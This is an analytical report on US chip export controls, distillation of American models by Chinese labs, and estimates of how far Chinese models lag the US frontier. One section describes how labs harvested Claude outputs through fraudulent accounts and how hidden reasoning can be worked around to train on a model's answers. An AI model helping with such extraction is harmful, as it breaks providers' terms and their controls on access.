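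The usual argument is that China would build its own chips with or without the controls. A national plan from 2014, eight years before the October 2022 controls, set the goal of a world-leading chip industry by 2030. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, defends the controls most firmly. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said the most advanced chips were "simply not for sale" and welcomed the November rule as protection for America's lead in AI.

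The H200 episode supports Moolenaar's side on one point, that sales alone are unlikely to keep China dependent for long. When Washington offered China a much better chip, Beijing restricted imports even though Chinese companies wanted more computing power. But the controls may have influenced Beijing's choice. After four years of bans and reversals, including an H20 that went from legal to banned to legal within months, Chinese officials had good reason to distrust any supply that Washington could cut off.

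In 2026, a Chinese lab loses the same computing power whether Washington or Beijing blocks the chips. If Beijing admitted the 600,000 H200s, Chinese companies would gain the computing power of almost 300 of the clusters that trained V3. While those chips stay in Hong Kong, part of the shortage comes from China's effort to stop relying on American suppliers, and that part would continue even if Washington dropped every restriction on the H200.

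## How much of the catching up comes from training on US models' outputs?

Training on American models' outputs has probably saved Chinese labs a few months, but it doesn't seem to explain most of their progress. There is good evidence that several labs did it on a large scale, but much weaker evidence about how much it improved their models. o3 may have been a minor source, since OpenAI hid its reasoning and US agencies don't list it among the source models for DeepSeek and Moonshot.

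### How one model learns from another

Developers call this technique distillation. They put many questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and keep the best responses. They then train their own model, the student, to produce the same text one token at a time. For each token, the error is

error = −ln p

where p is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. If the student gave that token a 10% chance, the error is 2.30. If it gave it a 90% chance, the error is 0.11. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the average error, so the student gradually comes to write like the teacher.

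Using US models' outputs appeals to labs with few chips because they pay for each hard answer once and can reuse it in training. A former Alibaba engineer made this point to Reuters, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

How much a model can learn from another model's outputs depends on how much of the reasoning they include. On a hard math problem, R1 might write 5,000 tokens of attempts, checks and corrections, and another model can train on all of them. o3 showed users only its answer and a summary of its reasoning. Training on those gives a model examples of good solutions, but not of how o3 noticed and corrected its mistakes. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, Lambert and Brand describe full reasoning, together with a record of the tools the model used, as perfect training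 data.

Hiding a model's reasoning makes the model harder to copy but doesn't prevent copying. A lab can use the US model's final answers to grade its own model's attempts, then train on the reasoning in the attempts that match. This fails on problems too hard for the lab's own model, because it produces no successful attempts to train on.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University showed in November 2024 that o1's answers could still be useful for training other models, even though o1 also hid its reasoning. They selected about 5,000 of its answers and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

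### What American companies and agencies allege

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it gave no details. In February 2026 it told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek had already told reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from web pages, which can contain text generated by other models.

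The most specific published figures are in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens from its exchanges, or about 7,700 tokens per exchange. The table applies the same rate to the other two labs.

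| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens | Skills the lab sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 100 billion | Programming agents and tool use |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 26 billion | Agents, programming, data analysis and vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.2 billion | Reasoning and grading other models' answers |

DeepSeek, the lab at the center of the argument about o3, accounts for only about 1% of the exchanges. Its 1.2 billion tokens would still be useful, since Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion. Some of DeepSeek's requests were for written-out reasoning, which would have been more valuable than plain answers.

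Anthropic competes with these labs and supports export controls, so it has an interest in showing that they depend on American models. But it can see who uses its service. It says it identified the labs from network addresses and request details, and that in some cases other companies saw the same activity. Its evidence is strongest for MiniMax, which it caught before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic can't directly observe how much the outputs improved the finished models.

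Anthropic followed this with a 154-page report on seven Chinese labs in September. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that China's internet regulator then began investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent sensitive user data to Claude. The investigation raises the possibility that some of the traffic came from the labs' own users, but it concerns data security and doesn't confirm distillation.

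The most disputed accusation concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. On July 22, 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. He presented no evidence that K3 had learned from Fable's outputs (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes outside experts who called the accusation "reckless" and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

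The gap between the two releases may have been longer than Xian suggested. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Fable's release 114 days after mid-February, around June 9, which would have given Moonshot five weeks. That is still too short to build a model of K3's size from scratch, but it's long enough to collect outputs and use them in the last stage of training, since DeepSeek's final run for R1 took only about 80 hours. So Xian's reply rebuts the claim that Moonshot copied all of K3 from Fable, but not the narrower claim that Fable helped.

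In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest allegation. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describes distillation as the "core" of the companies' strategy. It also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3.

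The advisory lists the American models each company used and the skills it wanted, but the lists don't show how the agencies linked particular outputs to particular Chinese models. Some of the dates are also wrong or very loose. The advisory says DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, so neither could have contributed to R1 or R1-0528, although both came out before DeepSeek's V3.2.

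The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it excludes the data DeepSeek got through distillation. That data would have been cheap to buy. At Claude Sonnet's list price of $15 per million output tokens, 1.2 billion tokens cost at most $18,000, and MiniMax's 100 billion cost at most $1.5 million. The large expense missing from DeepSeek's figure is what the American companies paid to develop the teacher model.

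### How Chinese officials and developers responded

Chinese officials have denied the accusations and defended the practice. The Chinese embassy called an April 2026 White House memo on distillation "pure slander" (PC Gamer, *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*). After the September advisory, the commerce ministry called the claims groundless, said distillation was a common practice that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A foreign ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to self-reliance but had not read the specific reports (Global Times (2026), *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*).

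The three labs that Anthropic accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common. Anthropic itself calls it legitimate and says leading labs routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It isn't illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. In talks with American officials in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against cases that amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no firm commitment.

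Reuters' documents show that distillation is ordinary practice in China, including at a leading lab. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. But this was a narrow use of models that don't reason at length, so it is weak evidence of how Alibaba reached o3's level that July.

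People who know the labs disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side gave a measurement.

### What smaller models gained from R1

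The clearest measurements come from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into several smaller Qwen2.5 models in January 2025. DeepSeek had permission and full access to R1's reasoning, so these results show what distillation can do in good conditions. Epoch AI collected the figures in the table.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
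| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter student reached 91% of R1's score on AIME and 87% on GPQA Diamond. The smallest student reached only 36% of R1's AIME score and was barely above chance on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options gives 25%. It still did well on MATH, a set of easier problems, so a lab that published only MATH scores could make it look almost as good as R1.

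DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone. After more than 10,000 training steps, it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, about 26 points below the version distilled from R1. For a model of that size, distilling from a stronger model worked far better than reinforcement learning and took much less compute.

But the student didn't save anything on its initial training. If Qwen2.5-32B learned from 18 trillion tokens, as the larger 72-billion-parameter version did, its initial training took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations:

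6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10^24

V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The 14-billion-parameter student took less than half that and came within about 10 points of R1 on AIME and 12 on GPQA Diamond. So distillation can replace a lot of reinforcement learning and some of the initial training, but a student still needs a capable base model.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a lab match a model's broad abilities with several times less compute. OpenAI's mini models suggest a similar saving. They plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Even this may overstate the saving, because the mini models do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. Models distilled from R1 suggest a much larger saving on MATH than on GPQA Diamond,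 so the answer depends heavily on the test.

### Why labs still need reinforcement learning

Distillation mostly helps early in post-training, when the model learns by imitating examples. Nathan Lambert argues that this stage matters less than it used to. In earlier generations, a million good examples from Claude or GPT could have taken a model close to the frontier. Labs now get most of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Lambert and Brand think that outputs from an American model might still gain a Chinese lab a few months in a specific area.

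The technology writer Ben Thompson takes the opposite view. He argues that reinforcement learning makes distillation more useful, because a strong American model can grade the student model's attempts. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, which gives his argument some support.

Lambert objects that such grading would be too slow and expensive. A large run can involve 20 to 40 million attempts. Grading 30 million attempts of 50,000 tokens each, at $5 per million tokens, would cost $7.5 million, more than the official cost of training V3 and R1 combined. A large lab could pay that, so speed is probably the better objection. Even if all of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges had been for grading, they would have covered under 3% of the 5.3 million answers that R1-Zero generated during training. But DeepSeek could have used Claude's grades to train its own grader, and 150,000 might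 have been enough for that.

Training on a stronger model's outputs doesn't always produce a better model. Lambert notes that the best public set of reasoning examples came from QwQ-32B, an old Alibaba model, and that many researchers have failed to improve on that set by using stronger models. Nobody has a good explanation, but a model may learn best from text close to what it could already write. If so, access to the newest American model may help less than the accusations imply.

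Lambert adds that if distillation were enough, any lab could catch up with Kimi K3 or Z.ai's GLM models by training on their outputs, and none has. His argument is weaker for K3 than for the GLM models because K3 had been out for only about a week when he made it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better evidence that Chinese labs can do more than imitate, since its reinforcement learning used no examples from a teacher model.

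### How many months distillation could be worth

Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress gives a rough way to convert a compute saving into time. If a smaller lab's effective compute grows 18-fold a year, a threefold saving is worth

ln 3 / ln 18 ≈ 0.38 years, or about 4.6 months

The same rate predicts how far behind a lab would be without distillation. The table compares that prediction with the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI measured.

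| Leader's advantage in compute | Expected lag without distillation | Time left to explain | Saving that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 6.7 months | None | None |
| 10 times | 9.6 months | 2.6 months | 1.9 times |
| 20 times | 12.4 months | 5.4 months | 3.7 times |

With a tenfold gap in compute, distillation would account for at most about two and a half months of the catching up if nothing else were slowing Chinese labs down. Copying published ideas probably explains part of it, which would make distillation's share smaller. But if Chinese labs have worse data or learn of new methods late, distillation could also be making up for those problems, in which case its benefit would be larger than the table suggests. Distillation would be worth much more than five months only if the compute gap were well over 20 times or some other handicap were large.

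### Does Kimi K3's weakness at hacking point to distillation?

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's uneven abilities are a sign of distillation. K3 did well on general tests but scored less than half as high as the leading American models on ExploitBench. Anthropic blocks advanced cyberattack requests, so a collection of Claude's outputs would contain a lot of programming but very little hacking. A model trained on those outputs could have the same gap.

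But Chinese models also fall behind on tasks Claude would answer freely. K3 was far behind the best Western models on FrontierMath's research problems, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points on colored-grid puzzles. Chinese models seem to struggle with long, unfamiliar tasks in general, including hacking. K3 also scored not far below GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench, which suggests an ordinary lag of some months. American labs may simply have done more reinforcement learning on security tasks.

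K3's weakness is therefore only slight evidence of distillation. Suppose the weak result had a 90% chance of occurring if Moonshot relied on Claude and a 70% chance if it didn't. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that Moonshot relied on Claude should then raise that estimate to 56%. A better test would compare K3's scores on two equally hard sets of security tasks, one that Claude answers and one that it refuses.

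### Can a lab that learns from a teacher be first?

If reaching o3's level had required training on o3's outputs, no Chinese lab could have reached it before OpenAI. But a Chinese lab could still have sold the first cheap model at that level, because OpenAI might have taken a long time to make a cheap version.

A model's owner usually has a large head start in distilling it, because the owner can begin as soon as training ends, while outsiders have to wait for the release. OpenAI released o4-mini on the same day as o3, so o4-mini was finished before any outside lab could buy answers from the released o3. OpenAI has not said whether it distilled o4-mini from o3, but Epoch AI regards the company's mini models as distillations of larger ones.

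The teacher model's owner also has better training data than an outsider. It can read the teacher's hidden reasoning and see the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token. If the teacher gave "so" a 60% chance and "thus" 35%, the owner can train the student on both numbers, while an outsider sees only the word the teacher wrote.

A lab other than the model's owner has a better chance of being first at a price the owner has not yet reached. Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking 100 days after o3 and 13 days before OpenAI released GPT-5 mini. DeepSeek released the first version of V4 Flash a year after o3 and three months before OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna. Alibaba and DeepSeek both had time to train on o3's outputs, although that isn't evidence that they did.

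Learning from an older teacher sets no such limit, because reinforcement learning can take a student past its teacher. A lab that trained on GPT-4o's outputs could in principle have reached o3's level before OpenAI. No lab did, but a lab with much less compute would probably have been late whether or not it had a teacher, so the order of the releases can't show which labs depended on one.

A lab that depends on a teacher model is exposed if it loses access to that model. Kratsios argued in April 2026 that foreign labs' distilled abilities may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). American labs could also keep their strongest models private or sell them only to chosen customers. At the rate of progress used above, a lab that lost a threefold saving would fall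 about four and a half months further behind.

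## How far behind are Chinese labs, and is the gap closing?

In early December 2026, the best Chinese model was about three months behind the best public American model on one broad index. Other estimates from the second half of 2026 mostly range from four to seven months. Chinese labs now match each leading American model sooner than they matched o3. But American models are improving faster, so the same lag means a larger difference in ability than it did in 2025.

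As with o3, each time a Chinese lab matched an older frontier model, an American company was already selling a cheaper model at that level.

### Two kinds of lag

scaling01 separates two questions that people often mix up. The backward-looking lag is the time since the frontier stood where the follower stands now. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. Past scores are enough to measure the first, but the second is a forecast.

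The two can differ widely, as they did on August 7, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. The best Chinese model then was Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, with an ECI score of 145.8. American models had passed that score with o3 less than four months earlier. But no Chinese model reached GPT-5's score of 150 until April 20, 2026, more than eight months later.

If both sides improve steadily, the arithmetic is simple:

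backward lag = gap in points ÷ leader's points per year

forward lag = gap in points ÷ follower's points per year

If a follower is 8 points behind and both sides gain 16 points a year, the follower matches the frontier of six months ago and will reach today's frontier in six months. If the follower gains only 12 points a year, reaching today's frontier will take eight months. Actual scores also rise in jumps. After Qwen3 Thinking, the best Chinese score rose by less than a point in the rest of 2025.

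### Why the estimates differ

Nearly all published estimates are backward-looking, but they disagree. The table compares figures from Epoch AI, scaling01, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The cyber estimate is Epoch AI's, reported by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Source and date | Follower | Measure | Lag |
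|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese models, average since 2023 | ECI | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models, average since 2023 | ECI | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models, average for January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
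| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Cyber version of the ECI | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 months |

Nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights, so Epoch AI's three general estimates differ largely because of the rule for what counts as a match. For the seven-month figure, a Chinese model had to come within one point of the American one. For open-weight models, Epoch AI used its more lenient test, in which an open-weight model only has to come out ahead in 5% of resampled datasets. Requiring a strictly higher score would raise the average lag from four months to six.

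For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's data on May 28, 2026, with a score of 151.6. The American frontier had passed that score on November 18, 2025, with Gemini 3 Pro, so the strict lag was 6.3 months. If the lenient test also counts K2.6 as level with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro, which score two to three points higher, then the frontier didn't move clearly ahead until February 5, 2026, and the lag falls to 3.7 months.

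The average lag also depends on the period measured. No Chinese model passed GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024. That 14-month wait raises the average since 2023 but has little to do with how Chinese labs are doing now.

Raschka's figure depends on the day the lag is measured. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's score, on September 1, 2026. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3, because the lag grows by a day every day until the lab that is behind releases something better. Moonshot had sold access to the model since October 23, so the lag would start at 52 days if we compared labs instead of open weights.

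The average lag over many days is therefore longer than the lag on release day. A lab that releases a model every four months, and is two months behind on each release day, is four months behind on average.

The choice of tests made the largest difference for Kimi K3. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, it fell between Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, released 49 and 37 days earlier. On the ECI, scaling01 placed it between GPT-5.3 Codex (February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (March). scaling01 notes that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and thinks it measures everyday usefulness more than general ability.

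Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, shows the same split. Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025) reports that it ranked second in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2025. On the ECI, it was 4.4 points behind GPT-5 and slightly below o3.

Lags tend to be longer on tests of particular skills. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April), while the leaders had reached 171. Some of those scores come from only a few tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was eight months behind also relied partly on unfamiliar tasks.

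### What Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro achieved

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for V4 Pro. K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index, and it and Fable 5 led a test of writing efficient code for AI chips. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone".

Axios's verdict was too strong. K3 had caught up in some kinds of coding, but on FrontierMath it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, but none tested long documents or cyber skills, and scaling01 thought none was a serious mathematics test. scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for K3 (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2), about the level of the best American models in early February.

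K3.1 Pro followed three months later. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. As with R1, the gain came from further training of an existing base model. Moonshot reported 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis, an outside tester, supports that result with its own score of 67.2% for K3.1 Pro.

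Willison reported that Artificial Analysis scored K3.1 Pro 55 on the day it went on sale, three points behind Opus 5.5 and two ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

These two gaps are probably not on the same scale. K3.1 Pro's score fell from 55 to about 46 or 47, although Moonshot had not announced a new version of the model. Artificial Analysis most likely changed its index in between, which can widen the gaps between models as well as lower their scores.

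But much of the widening was probably real. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models the same month. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, five points above the previous record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Raschka's comparison suggests that K3.1 Pro is about as capable as Fable 5.1, which scores 166. If so, K3.1 Pro was about three points behind the best American models at launch and about eight points behind 17 days later.

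The same thing had happened in April, when Kimi K2.6 came out three points behind the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index (Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026)). Within ten days, OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 had widened the gap to six points (Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026)). K3 also started within three points of the leader in July, and headlines about China catching up tend to appear around releases like these, when the gap is smallest.

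### Did a cheap American model come first again?

The table follows four American models from their release to the first cheaper American match and the first Chinese one. The first three rows use the strict definition of a match and Epoch AI's scores, except for scaling01's preliminary score for K3.

| Model to match | Released | First cheaper American match | First Chinese match | Time to Chinese match |
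|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (147.3) | April 16, 2025 | o3 after its price cut, June 10, 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2), January 27, 2026 | 9.4 months |
| GPT-5 (150.0) | August 7, 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash (150.9), December 17, 2025 | Kimi K2.6 (151.6), April 20, 2026 | 8.4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3) | February 5, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6), February 19, 2026 | Kimi K3 (about 155.5), July 16, 2026 | 5.3 months |
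| Claude Fable 5 (160) | June 9, 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol (168), by October 23, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, by October 23, 2026 | At most 4.5 months |

Chinese models came close to GPT-5 before Kimi K2.6 passed it. Kimi K2.5 was within two points of GPT-5 in January 2026, and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 was almost level with it on April 7. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max preview passed GPT-5 on the same day as K2.6.

Opus 4.6 represents the early 2026 frontier in this comparison, but GPT-5.3 Codex, released the same day, scored 0.6 points higher, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released two weeks later, scored 1.3 points higher. K3's preliminary score is too uncertain to show whether it matched those two as well.

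The last row uses a different index, the Progress Index, for K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro scored 337, which no closed model reached before Fable 5.1, so it must have been ahead of Fable 5. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the same list price, was already on sale when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro.

The o3 pattern recurred, but the American head start was shorter, at about four months for GPT-5 and almost five for Opus 4.6, compared with more than seven for o3. Google sold Gemini 3.1 Pro at $2/$12, less than half of Opus 4.6's $5/$25.

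Over the same period, Moonshot took less time to match earlier frontier models, but its own models lost much of their price advantage. K2.5 had cost about $3 per million output tokens, but Artificial Analysis (2026) listed K2.6 at $4 and K3 at $15, which was more than Gemini 3.1 Pro cost.

Chinese labs have kept their lead in open weights. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, reached roughly Fable 5's level on December 1, 2026, four weeks after Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights. The gap is much smaller than in August 2025, when OpenAI's best open-weight model scored below o1.

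### Is the gap closing?

The time to match each new American model has fallen by about half since o3. Cloutier and colleagues found a similar speed-up by looking at the first important closed model of each era. Open models took 8.5 months to catch up with o1-preview, which began the reasoning era, and 4.8 months for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which the researchers treat as the start of the agent era.

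That comparison depends on which model it starts from. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released six days before Opus 4.5, scored almost four points higher on the ECI. Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April but was still two points below Gemini 3 Pro. In Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was also ahead of Opus 4.5, and open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2.

American labs are also releasing models faster. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the agent era, down from 120 days in the reasoning era. At those rates, a lag of 8.5 months in the reasoning era was about two releases, while a lag of 4.8 months in the agent era is nearly three.

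The best ECI score has also been rising faster. From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, it rose 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 points a year, compared with about 14 a year before that. A four-month lag therefore used to mean a gap of 4.7 points and now means a gap of 6.3.

The gap in points has no clear trend. Epoch AI put the average gap for open-weight models at 7 points in October 2025 and 8 points for January to May 2026. Mozilla reports a 5-point gap on September 1, after K3 came out, but Fable 5.2 has since raised the frontier by a lot.

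One measure does suggest that open models are gaining. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need. That length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. In September, the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If both trends continued, the difference would disappear in about 11 months:

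log₂(1.74) ÷ (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 0.80 ÷ 0.075 ≈ 11 months

Small changes in either doubling time would change that date a lot, and earlier forecasts based on the same kind of extrapolation have been inaccurate.

Models with high scores also don't always do well at real work. Mantell and Stewart describe a test in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work. No model could do the work reliably. The best closed models did well on coding and data analysis, but open-weight models struggled even with these. Similarly, K3 beat Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' set of tests, but the SemiAnalysis team preferred Fable for daily work.

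### How the forecasts turned out

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted in 2025 that a Chinese lab would overtake the leading American labs on a major leaderboard within a year. Its *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* says this requires ranking first on a broad leaderboard and keeping the lead through routine updates. K3 ranked first in web-interface code, but that category was too narrow to count. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models came second in November 2025, third in July 2026 and second again in October. The prediction seems to have failed, though Chinese models were only a few points behind.

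Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a trend line on the same index and projected that the open-weight lag would reach zero on December 3, 2026. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. Dborin had not taken the projected date very seriously because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks, which proved the better predictor, had stayed flat at just under five months.

*Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, February 2026) predicted that a lag of six to nine months would most likely continue. That fits the results for cyber skills and furniture assembly, and Epoch AI's average under the strict rule, but K3 and K3.1 Pro lagged by less on general indexes. Lambert had expected this kind of disagreement, arguing that public benchmarks are easier to train for than the skills that matter most.

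scaling01's forecast may have erred in the other direction. In July 2026, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with an estimated ECI score of 161, in March 2027 based on the overall Chinese trend, or in late December 2026 based on Moonshot's own. If K3.1 Pro is as close to Fable 5.1 on the ECI as it is on the Progress Index, Moonshot got there in October. scaling01 also projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, which is still open.

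In January 2025, Amodei predicted that labs with fewer chips would fall behind as leaders spent more on reinforcement learning. Measured in time, that has not happened. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at release, K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64. But *How far behind are open models?*, which covers 17 benchmarks and came out before K3, found the smallest gap around R1's release. Across measures, the lag has not clearly grown or shrunk, which is still better for Chinese labs than Amodei expected.

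### What could change the lag

**Unreleased American models.** Public comparisons can understate the lead, because American labs often have a stronger model than the one they sell. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, and the company announced it on April 7 without a general release. The public got Fable 5, which scores about a point lower, on June 9. If K3.1 Pro reached that level on October 23, it did so 4.5 months after Fable 5's public release but almost eight months after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview.

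Chinese labs also finish models before they release them, so the difference between the labs themselves is smaller than eight months. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the US might add about a month. Long release delays aren't new. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it.

AI that speeds up AI research could widen the gap, because a lab with better models could improve them faster. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

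This would affect the two lags differently. Suppose a follower is 8 points behind and both sides gain 16 points a year, so each lag is six months. If the leader then doubles its speed to 32 points a year and the follower's speed stays the same, the gap after a year is 24 points. The follower is now where the leader was nine months earlier, but at its own speed it would need 18 months to reach the leader's current level. The usual estimates look backward, so they would show only the modest increase from six months to nine.

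Chinese labs can use AI in their research too, and K3 is already good at writing efficient chip code. But they have fewer chips to test the resulting ideas on, because only about 10% of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022 has gone to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Chip limits could also delay releases. EconoTimes reported in November that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected that month, might not come out until 2027.

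Chinese labs could also stop publishing the weights of their best models. Epoch AI says Alibaba already sells Qwen3-Max without releasing its weights. EconoTimes describes a document attributed to DeepSeek that sorts models into three tiers and allows public weights for one tier under certain conditions.

If Chinese labs withheld their weights, the open-weight lag would be a poor measure of their ability. Had Moonshot kept K3.1 Pro's weights private, Raschka's figure for the best open-weight model on December 3 could have been as high as 177 days, the lag of Amazon's Ergo, even though Moonshot's model would have been just as capable. Outsiders would also find it harder to test Chinese models on their own hardware.

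Closing their weights could also slow Chinese labs down. Lambert argues that the labs benefit from building on one another's published work, which lets good ideas spread quickly. A lab that closed its models might earn more from them, but if its rivals did the same, each would have to make more of its own discoveries with a limited supply of chips.
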